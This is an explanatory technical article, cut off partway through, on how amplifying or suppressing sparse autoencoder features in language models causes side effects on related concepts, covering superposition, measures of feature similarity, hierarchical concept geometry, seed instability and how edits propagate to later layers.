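# Off-target effects on related concepts when a learned feature is amplified or suppressed

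## Features, dictionaries and what it means to turn one up or down

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers turned up a learned component of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on discussions of gender bias. The model's gender-bias score rose by 10%, and its age-bias score rose by 13%, although the component does not necessarily activate on discussions of age bias.

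A *feature* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite a larger model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a very large stock. Many features match a *concept*, meaning anything a person can name, such as dogs, the Golden Gate Bridge or gender bias. *Steering* means changing a model's internal activity while it runs in order to change its behaviour. Amplifying a feature is meant to produce more of its concept, and suppressing it is meant to produce less. An *off-target effect*, or side effect, is a change in any concept or behaviour other than the intended one.

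### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an *activation vector*, with a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the *residual stream* as the chain of connections that runs straight through the network from input to output, with each block reading the current vector and writing to it. An edit to the residual stream at one layer therefore changes the input to every later layer.

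Most work on features assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. A token's vector is then roughly a sum of some amount of the "French text" direction, some amount of the "dog" direction, and so on. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this picture and a complication. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model may well use more concepts than that. When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, some of the directions must overlap.

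The inner product of two directions of length 1 measures their overlap exactly. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, and negative for directions that point partly against each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a small example in which three directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other, so that every pair has an inner product of −1/2. If one concept is present at strength *t*, the reading along its own direction is *t* and the reading along each of the other two is −*t*/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, which is the same result as when none is present. Concepts can therefore share space with little interference as long as they seldom occur together.

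By the same arithmetic, an edit that pushes the vector by 1 along the first direction lowers the readings along the other two by 1/2 each. If the text involves one of those other concepts, the edit weakens that concept.

Which other concepts are affected depends on how the network arranges its feature directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where directions share a subspace because the concepts are related. In its example, five concepts (rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails) are represented in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors share one subspace, and heads and tails share another at right angles to it. Amplifying or suppressing "rock" can therefore disturb "paper" and "scissors" but not "heads".

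How closely a large trained model follows this picture is less certain. *Toy Models of Superposition* drew its results from small artificial networks and says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers don't know the true directions in a real network, so they have to estimate them.

### The sparse autoencoder

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their encoder computes how active each feature is:

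$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector with which the encoder reads feature $i$, and $a_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is never negative. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

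$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{b}$ is another learned offset, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the *decoder direction* of feature $i$: the vector that the feature adds when it is active. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

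The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activation, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. Multiplying each activation by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match.

The full set of features is the *dictionary*. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

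The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and has no term for whether a feature matches a concept. People label the features afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which a feature activates most strongly or by having a language model summarise them. Training can lower the loss by splitting one concept among several features, or by having a specific feature activate in place of a general one in some cases.

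A feature also has an encoder vector for reading and a decoder vector for writing, and the two can point in different directions. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector, which may pick up on more than the signal of interest, and the decoder as the part that generates the activation. This is why steering uses the decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$.

People who work with a popular open model no longer need to train their own dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen language models, provides two versions of a dictionary for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 544 dictionaries in total. Each has between roughly 32,000 and 128,000 features. The encoder keeps only the 50 or 100 largest activations on each token, instead of using a penalty on activation. Shi and colleagues count more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models in an earlier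 release, Gemma Scope.

### Four ways to change a feature

**Adding.** The plainest intervention adds a multiple of the decoder direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ amplifies the feature when positive and suppresses it when negative. The Qwen team found that one of their models kept switching to Chinese when prompted in English, and they stopped this by suppressing a single Chinese-language feature. They also turned the continuation of a modern story into classical prose by activating a feature for classical Chinese.

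**Clamping.** Here the experimenter fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$. The standard procedure, which Jørgensen and Hansen take from Templeton and colleagues, first sets aside the reconstruction error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, then replaces $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ by $c$ in the decoder's sum, and finally puts the error back. Every other term cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

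Without the step that restores the error, the edit would also delete everything the dictionary does not capture, which would itself be a large side effect.

Clamping is thus a form of adding in which the amount depends on the context. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, likens the difference to that between open-loop and closed-loop control. A fixed addition pushes equally hard whatever state the model is in, and over a long output the pushes can compound. A clamp stops pushing once the target is reached. (The clamp in that paper fixes the vector's projection on a direction, whereas the formula above fixes a feature's activation. Setting the projection to zero removes whatever lies along the direction, including the part that overlapping features put there.)

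Zeroing a feature (clamping it at $c = 0$) subtracts exactly what the feature was contributing and does nothing where it was inactive. This can be a weak way to remove a concept. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried it on a feature for evolution and natural selection in a small Gemma model. On one biology question, the model gave the right answer with probability above 0.99, and zeroing the feature made no noticeable difference. The model switched to a wrong answer only when they clamped the feature at about −18 to −20.

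The last method, **negative scaling**, multiplies the feature's activation by a negative number, so that $f_i$ becomes $-k f_i$ and the vector changes by $-(1+k) f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The change is largest where the feature was most active. Farrell and colleagues preferred to clamp the feature to a fixed negative value only where it is active, which removed about as much knowledge as scaling did, with fewer side effects. Both methods give the feature a value that the encoder can never produce, because ReLU does not output negative numbers. Anthropic's researchers suspected that additive steering may also create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

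For example, suppose a feature for the sea has an activation of 8 in a passage about sailing, 2 in a recipe for fish soup and 0 in a page of tax advice, and its decoder direction has length 1. The table gives the push along that direction.

| Intervention | Tax advice (0) | Fish soup (2) | Sailing (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp to 5 | +5 | +3 | −3 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −2 | −8 |
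| Scale by −1 | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| Clamp to −5 where active | 0 | −7 | −13 |

Clamping the sea feature to 5 amplifies it in the tax advice and the soup but suppresses it in the sailing passage. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used addition instead of clamping for this reason. An experiment that clamps a feature across many texts and averages the side effects may be mixing the effects of amplification and suppression.

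The reversal only happens when the target lies inside the feature's natural range. An appendix to the later edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), expresses clamps as multiples of the highest activation seen in the training data, usually between −10 and 10. A clamp at 5 times that maximum amplifies the feature in practically any text. Clamps at around 100 times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

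Strengths do not carry over from one model to another, though. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) tried to copy Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration in which turning up a feature made Claude's replies centre on the Golden Gate Bridge. The copy used an Eiffel Tower feature in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so five to ten times the maximum would be roughly 25 to 50, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish. At a strength of 8, the model presented itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but showed no obvious effect when asked for business ideas. At 11, it broke down on the first question and clearly mentioned the tower in response to the second. Louapre also found that clamping the feature introduced the concept more reliably than adding to it, without harming fluency, which contradicts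 earlier benchmark results on Gemma models.

Published descriptions do not always make clear which rule was used. Anthropic describes the gender-bias experiment as adding a constant along the feature's direction, but refers readers to the earlier paper on Claude 3 Sonnet for details, where the method is a clamp.

### The case for clean steering

Duan describes the underlying hope as "one feature, one direction, and an effect that can be interpreted". As an argument, this requires four premises.

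1. The feature stands for one concept.
2. Its decoder direction barely overlaps with the directions of other features.
3. Later layers respond to a push along that direction alike in every context.
4. The model itself keeps the concept separate from related concepts.

If all four are true, changing the feature should change its concept and leave the rest of the model's behaviour as it was.

A label usually describes what activates a feature, but steering depends on what the feature causes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines whether the two might differ, and Anthropic's researchers concluded from their own results that there is no inherent reason for them to match.

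The second premise needs the word "barely" because some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap in this case, for directions of length 1. It implies that a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up, on average, to at least the ratio of features to dimensions, minus one. The Qwen-Scope dictionary for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of 16, so the average sum is at least 15. Spread evenly over all the other features, that is an overlap of about 0.015 with each, probably too little to matter in most cases. The overlap becomes a problem if it is concentrated on a few related features. There is some reason to expect this, because Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square near the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

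The results from Louapre's two prompts are some evidence against the third premise. Along the same direction, a strength of 8 worked on the question about identity but had no obvious effect on the request for business ideas. A strength of 11 worked on the request but turned the answer to the identity question into gibberish.

The fourth premise is about the model, not the dictionary, which limits what a larger dictionary could fix. Anthropic's researchers suggested that a larger dictionary might make off-target effects less diffuse, and it might if those effects come from features that mix concepts. But adding features in the same space also raises the minimum total overlap. At the 64 features per dimension of the widest Qwen-Scope dictionaries, the sum rises from 15 to 63. And if Claude 3 Sonnet itself links gender bias to age bias, no dictionary will separate them. The 13% rise in the age-bias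 score is compatible with a failure of any of the four premises.

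## What makes one feature a neighbour of another

Anthropic's researchers counted Alcatraz Island as a neighbour of the Golden Gate Bridge because the two features have similar decoder directions. Age bias is close to gender bias in a different sense, because turning up the gender-bias feature raised the scores for both. Features can also be close because they activate on the same text, or because people would say they mean similar things. A search for likely side effects that uses only one of these four criteria can miss neighbours that meet the others.

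### Four measures

The cheapest measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(i,j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions of length 1 is their inner product. Computing it requires only the dictionary's weights and no text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for comparing decoder vectors rather than encoder vectors, because two features with different encoders can still add nearly the same vector to the model's activations.

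To measure joint activation, researchers run the dictionary over a body of text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use the formula

$$\rho(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. The result is 0 if the features are never active on the same token, and 1 if their activations are always proportional. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) tried five alternatives that depend only on how often features are active together, and the choice among such measures matters. Suppose a general animal feature is active on 100 tokens and a dog feature on 10 of those, always at strength 1. Then $\rho$ is 10/√(100 × 10), or about 0.32. The Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared tokens by all tokens where either feature is active, is 0.1. The overlap coefficient, which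 divides by the smaller of the two counts, is 1.

To judge whether two features are similar in meaning, a person or a language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active, describes what each set of passages has in common, and compares the descriptions. For concepts that correspond to ordinary words, an alternative is to measure distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the relation "is a kind of", by counting the steps between the two words.

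For similarity of effect, Suvorikova and colleagues remove a feature's contribution and record the change in the model's output scores:

$$\mathbf{e}_i(\mathbf{x})=F\big(\mathbf{x}-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\big)-F(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $F$ stands for the rest of the model, from the edited layer to the output. Two features are close if removing them changes the output in the same way on the same tokens. The measure is the inner product of $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$, averaged over tokens and scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the rest of the model simply multiplied its input by a fixed matrix $J$, this would reduce to

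$$s_{\mathrm{effect}}(i,j)=\rho(i,j)\cdot\cos(J\mathbf{d}_i,\,J\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Real models are not linear, but the formula is a useful approximation for small edits. Two features that are never active together have an effect similarity of zero, even if their directions are very similar. Because $J$ can change angles, two perpendicular directions can have identical effects on the output.

The formula describes zeroing a feature. A fixed addition acts on every token, so the factor $\rho$ drops out and only the second cosine remains. Two features can therefore have nearly the same effect when added, even if their effects when zeroed are unrelated.

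### Where the measures part

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that comparing features by direction and by joint activation can give opposite results, even in a dictionary that reconstructs every vector perfectly. Two features can share a direction but never be active together, because each occurrence of that direction activates only one of them (cosine 1, joint activation 0), while two perpendicular features can always be active together (cosine 0, joint activation 1).

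Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that cosine and activation similarity agreed much better than this in practice. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the small language model GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between the two measures was 0.87, so either measure accounts for 87% of the variance in the other. One pair with a cosine of 0.99 activated strongly on the same inputs and raised the scores of similar next words. A feature for the phrase "make sure" in the larger dictionary had no counterpart in the smaller one, where its nearest neighbours by direction had cosines of around 0.3.

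However, each of those pairs takes one feature from each dictionary, so a high cosine often means that both autoencoders found the same feature. Side effects concern different features in the same dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. For features that recurred in every dictionary, the median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its match in another dictionary was 0.90. The median correlation with its nearest neighbour by direction in its own dictionary was at most 0.03. This may be because the training objective usually makes it wasteful to use two features on one token if they point in nearly the same direction. The result is compatible with the earlier figure of 0.87, since near-duplicates were rare in these dictionaries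 and many of the neighbours probably had cosines below 0.5. But the 0.87 figure is not evidence that neighbours within a dictionary activate together.

Features can also activate together without pointing the same way. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines networks trained on gene activity in single cells and groups features that activate together into modules. Decoder directions within a module are barely more alike than those in different modules, with average cosines that differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The link between joint activation and direction seems stronger in language models, where *The Geometry of Concepts* finds that features for code and mathematics form a region of their own and that joint activation helps to predict where a feature lies.

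Features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. In dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, *Llama Scope* (2024) took a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and found its closest neighbours by direction. A language model described all 36 features in the resulting cluster as concerning wars, pandemics, disasters or similar events. This is a single hand-picked cluster, though, and the paper warns that cosine does not measure meaning directly. One reason for caution is that two features can be close in direction because of spelling. When Leask and colleagues broke decoder directions into components, the direction for Albert Einstein contained components for science, famous people and German, but also one for words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby contained a component for words starting with R.

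A feature's decoder direction doesn't always predict the effect of suppressing it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features whose decoder direction is correct but whose encoder almost never selects them. Zeroing such a feature does almost nothing, though adding its direction still affects the model. Comparing features in pairs can also miss their combined effects. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features that each have a low cosine with a third can together move the activations far enough to switch it on.

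### Animal, dog and cat

Parents and children in a hierarchy are a hard case because a change in one should cause some change in the other. Text that mentions more dogs, for example, also mentions more animals. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make this precise for a model's last layer, where the score of each possible next word is the inner product of the model's final vector with a vector for that word. Adding a vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently, such as the language of the text. It should also leave the relative probability of "mammal" and "bird" unchanged, because a vector that favoured mammals would be a mixture of two concepts.

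From these requirements they prove that, for a parent $w$ and child $z$,

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_w \perp (\boldsymbol{\ell}_z-\boldsymbol{\ell}_w)$$

The vector for "dog" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. The right angle lies between the parent and the refinement, so parent and child are not perpendicular: their cosine is the parent's length divided by the child's. If the animal vector and the refinement both have length 1, the cosine between "animal" and "dog" is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If "cat" has a refinement of the same length, perpendicular to the one for "dog", the cosine between the siblings is 0.5. (The theorem does not fix the angle between the two refinements.)

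In the same theory, two concepts' vectors can point in similar directions even if adding one does not affect the other's words. In the ideal case, a concept's vector has the same inner product with every word that falls under the concept, and zero with every other word. Adding the dog vector then raises the scores of dog words and leaves those of cat words unchanged, although the dog vector contains the whole animal vector. The rest of the dog vector cancels the animal vector's effect on words for other animals. Park and colleagues do not expect this to hold exactly in a trained model, and any incomplete cancellation would have a side effect on sibling concepts such as cat.

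They tested the theory on Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with 957 noun and verb categories from WordNet. For Gemma's nouns, words that were not used to estimate their category's vector had projections near 1 on it, and random words had projections near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors. In a conference talk on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared the cosines between concept vectors with distances in WordNet and concluded that the cosines reflect how the concepts are related in meaning.

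*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even between concepts that should not have them. The objection is serious because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The separation of held-out words from random ones is better evidence, since chance would not produce it. The theory also applies only to the last layer and to concepts with single-token names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that it cannot handle "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. Sparse autoencoders usually read earlier layers, and their training objective does not require an animal feature and a dog feature to have this relation.

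*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) provides some evidence about siblings inside dictionaries. It compares 22 features for words that begin with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter. Their median cosine was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072, although the larger dictionary also used a different sparsity setting. Both values are far below the cosine of 0.5 in the example above.

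### Doctors and hospitals, hot and cold

A doctor is not a kind of hospital, but texts mention the two together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that this sort of association also produces the hierarchical geometry. They start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which words appear near it. In an idealised version, the inner product of two word vectors is

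$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the two words and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding them close together. Words that are near each other in WordNet tend to appear together more often, and the average of $M$ falls roughly exponentially with distance. The curve fitted to a small taxonomy of organisms implies a cosine of about 0.29 between parent and child, and about 0.08 between siblings. Nava and Wyart prove that such a decay produces a geometry that separates broad branches first (animals from plants) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They found this pattern in word2vec and in the output word vectors of Gemma 2B.

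If they are right, direction does not distinguish "is a kind of" from "is found with". If "doctor" and "hospital" appear together five times as often as chance would predict, the formula gives 1.33, more than twice the 0.57 that the fitted curve gives for a parent concept and its child. Steering a concept could then put those that often appear with it at greater risk of off-target effects than those close to it in meaning.

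Joint activation is a less definite test of whether a doctor feature and a hospital feature are neighbours, because the result depends on the unit of text. Both may be active somewhere in most medical passages but seldom on the same word. They are neighbours if researchers count by passage, but may not be if they count by token.

Because a feature's activation cannot be negative, a dictionary needs two features to cover both ends of one line. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many such pairs among features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. The two features in such a pair have a decoder cosine near −1 and almost never activate together. Adding one's decoder direction is nearly the same as subtracting the other's,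 so amplifying one feature counteracts its partner.

One of these pairs in Gemma 2 2B tracked "casino facts" against "looking for a buyer" in one text and "healthcare" against "press conference" in another. No fixed description captures what the two features mean, and they are not antonyms like "hot" and "cold". Hot and cold are both temperatures and people often mention them together, so Park's theory and Nava and Wyart's would both allow them to have similar directions. The difference between the two vectors has hot at one end and cold at the other. Adding a "hot" direction might therefore increase talk of temperature generally, including cold, whereas adding "hot minus cold" should favour hot over cold.

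### How crowded real dictionaries are

Features chosen at random hardly overlap. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a paper on informal language, found a mean cosine between randomly sampled features of 0.0007 at one layer and 0.0014 at another. We can learn little from such averages about a feature's closest neighbours, because pairs of close neighbours are a tiny fraction of all pairs.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked at the nearest neighbour of every feature in several Gemma Scope dictionaries for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, to see whether many features crowd along curved families of related values. A random direction in that model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the nearest of 262,000 others. The features' cosines with their nearest neighbours were substantially higher than this,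 but only a small fraction were close to 1. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In one dictionary of about 262,000 features, every such neighbour was dead over a sample of more than 250 million tokens, and many of the live features paired with them responded to single digits or letters.

A meaningful fraction of features in a 7,680-feature dictionary for one layer of Inception-v1, an image classifier, did have a neighbour with a very high cosine similarity. Michaud and colleagues suggest that some may be duplicates. That dictionary's training penalises the sum of activations, so splitting an activation between two copies adds no penalty. Gemma Scope's training instead penalises the number of active features, so using both copies increases the penalty.

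Most features in Gemma Scope have neighbours clearly closer than expected by chance, but few have near-copies. So steering along one feature's direction will usually affect some related features, though only partially.

### Neighbours that change with the seed

All of these neighbourhoods come from particular dictionaries, and another training run would have produced different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of two dictionaries once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared,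 compared with 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone who looked up neighbours in only one of these dictionaries could miss an interpretable one. Researchers cannot use Gemma Scope to measure how large this problem is for its own features because every dictionary in the collection started from the same seed, according to what its developers told Paulo and Belrose.

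Later work found more overlap between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and many reappeared in nearly all of them. The smaller dictionaries probably explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found more sharing in smaller ones. Removing the recurring features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features responded more often to substrings, capitals and punctuation. They rarely recurred individually, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run, so the runs differed mostly in which directions within that subspace became features.

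Lim and colleagues found that features with closer neighbours were more likely to recur across seeds. They had expected crowded features to be the least reproducible, because a dense region leaves more freedom in where to place each direction. But between a feature that recurred and one that did not, the recurring feature had closer neighbours about 82% of the time. Matched features in the most crowded regions also agreed best in their activations. However, all the runs used the same data order, which probably made matches easier to find. Stability also nearly vanished in dictionaries with 256 active features per token.

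The seed objection therefore counts more against lists of named neighbours than against neighbourhoods themselves. It also doesn't make side effects arbitrary, because an added vector changes the model's activations in the same way whatever features an autoencoder lists beside it. The seed changes which of the affected concepts have a feature that a researcher could look up, so anyone who uses neighbours to decide what to test should take them from several dictionaries.

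## How a change to one feature reaches others

Suppose a researcher adds 5 units of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 2B. The angles between that direction and the other features' directions determine how far those features move at the same layer. The effects on later layers and on the model's output also depend on the computation in between, so the angles are much less useful for predicting them.

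### At the edited layer

Adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activation vector changes the reading along feature $j$'s encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$ by

$$\alpha\,\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

If each feature's encoder and decoder vectors are the same vector, of length 1, steering one feature changes another by the steering strength times the cosine between the two. At a strength of 5, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.4 gains 5 × 0.4 = 2.0.

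The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that sets a reading to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. If the neighbour's reading started at zero and its threshold is 1.5, the push switches it on. A push of strength 3 would raise the reading by only 1.2, leaving the neighbour off. Its activation jumps from 0 to 1.5 as the strength passes 3.75, so a test at low strength can miss this side effect.

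Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02 (1/√2304). A push of 5 along one feature's direction therefore moves a random feature's reading by about 0.1, which turns that feature on or off only if its reading was already within about 0.1 of the threshold.

Suppressing the feature with a push of −5 lowers the neighbour's reading by 2.0. If the neighbour was active at 3.0, its reading falls to 1.0, which is below the threshold, so it switches off. If it was inactive, it stays inactive. In the dictionary's readings, suppression therefore affects this neighbour only in texts where it was already active, whereas amplification can activate it in any text.

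The assumption about encoders and decoders is only roughly true. Shi and colleagues split any linear reading of a feature into the feature's own signal, cross-talk from other features and a residual. The cross-talk depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction, $\mathbf{e}_j$, and another's writing direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$. Training can reduce it by turning $\mathbf{e}_j$ slightly away from $\mathbf{d}_i$. In an idealised case with evenly spread directions and uncorrelated features, letting the two kinds of vector differ reduces the total error by a factor equal to the number of features per dimension. The true gain of the neighbour in the example could therefore be well below 2.0, or above it. Anyone with the dictionary's weights can compute $\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, which takes no more computation than the cosine.

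Even the exact figure applies only to the dictionary, which is not part of the model. It shows that the edited vector resembles one from a text about the neighbouring feature's concept, but later layers may respond to the two vectors differently.

### From the edited layer to the output

Let $u_j(\mathbf{x})$ be the activation of feature $j$ in a dictionary for a later layer, as a function of the vector $\mathbf{x}$ at the edited layer. For a small push, Duan approximates the change as

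$$\Delta u_j\approx\alpha\,\nabla u_j(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

The gradient $\nabla u_j(\mathbf{x})$ points in the direction in which a small change to $\mathbf{x}$ raises $u_j$ fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. For an active feature at the edited layer itself, the gradient is $\mathbf{e}_j$, which gives the overlap arithmetic again. For a later feature, it depends on the text and on every block in between. (Duan uses the formula only to motivate statistical forecasts of side effects.)

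Changing one feature can affect another even when the cosine between their directions is zero. Suppose a later block contains a unit that computes ReLU(*m* + *n* − 1), where *m* is the reading for a month and *n* is the reading for a day of the month. The unit writes its result along a "year" direction, which is perpendicular to the "month" direction. In a text that has just mentioned a day, with *n* = 2 and *m* = 0, raising *m* by 0.5 raises the unit's output by 0.5 and makes the model more likely to produce a year. The same change has no effect through this unit in a text with no day, where *n* and *m* are both 0.

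Some directions can also have no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that if such a direction exists, every steering vector has infinitely many alternatives with the same first-order effect. They also used different methods to compute two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and politeness. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the outputs scored about equally on the trait. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that barely affected the scores would also give similar results.

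The invented unit also shows why the formula fails at high strength. When *m* and *n* are both 0, the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change at any strength. But a push of 3 raises the unit's output to 2. The neighbour with a threshold of 1.5 is similar because its activation has a gradient of zero until it switches on.

Normalisation causes a less specific error. Each block in a model like Gemma 2 rescales the vector to a standard length before reading it. If the vector has length $L$ and the push is at right angles to it, rescaling multiplies everything that was there before by

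$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2/L^2}}$$

Adding a push at right angles to the activation vector makes the vector longer. If the model then rescales the vector to its original length, the features already in it shrink. They lose 0.5% of their strength when the push is one tenth as long as the vector, and 29% when it is equally long. The first-order formula leaves out this loss because a small push at right angles hardly changes the vector's length. Strong steering can therefore weaken every other feature, whether or not it is related to the target.

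*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that there are few theoretical accounts of how strength affects efficacy and distortion, but some measurements fit this picture. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), Soo, Chen and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with four kinds of vector, each scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the strength. Scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests stayed close to normal up to a strength of about 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. The pattern was similar for all four kinds, so the damage at high strength probably depends more on the length of the added vector than on its direction.

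### The same feature in different texts

A feature's side effects should change with the text if the gradient does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much these effects change. They applied it to three dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. One was a standard ReLU dictionary, one (TopK) kept a fixed number of the largest activations, and one (Matryoshka) nested smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

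For each feature, they take up to 64 contexts in which it is active. In each context, they remove the feature and record the change in the output scores, as Suvorikova and colleagues do, but they start from the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation vector. They scale each effect to length 1, leaving only its direction $\mathbf{v}_c$, and average the cosine over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

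$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_{c'}$$

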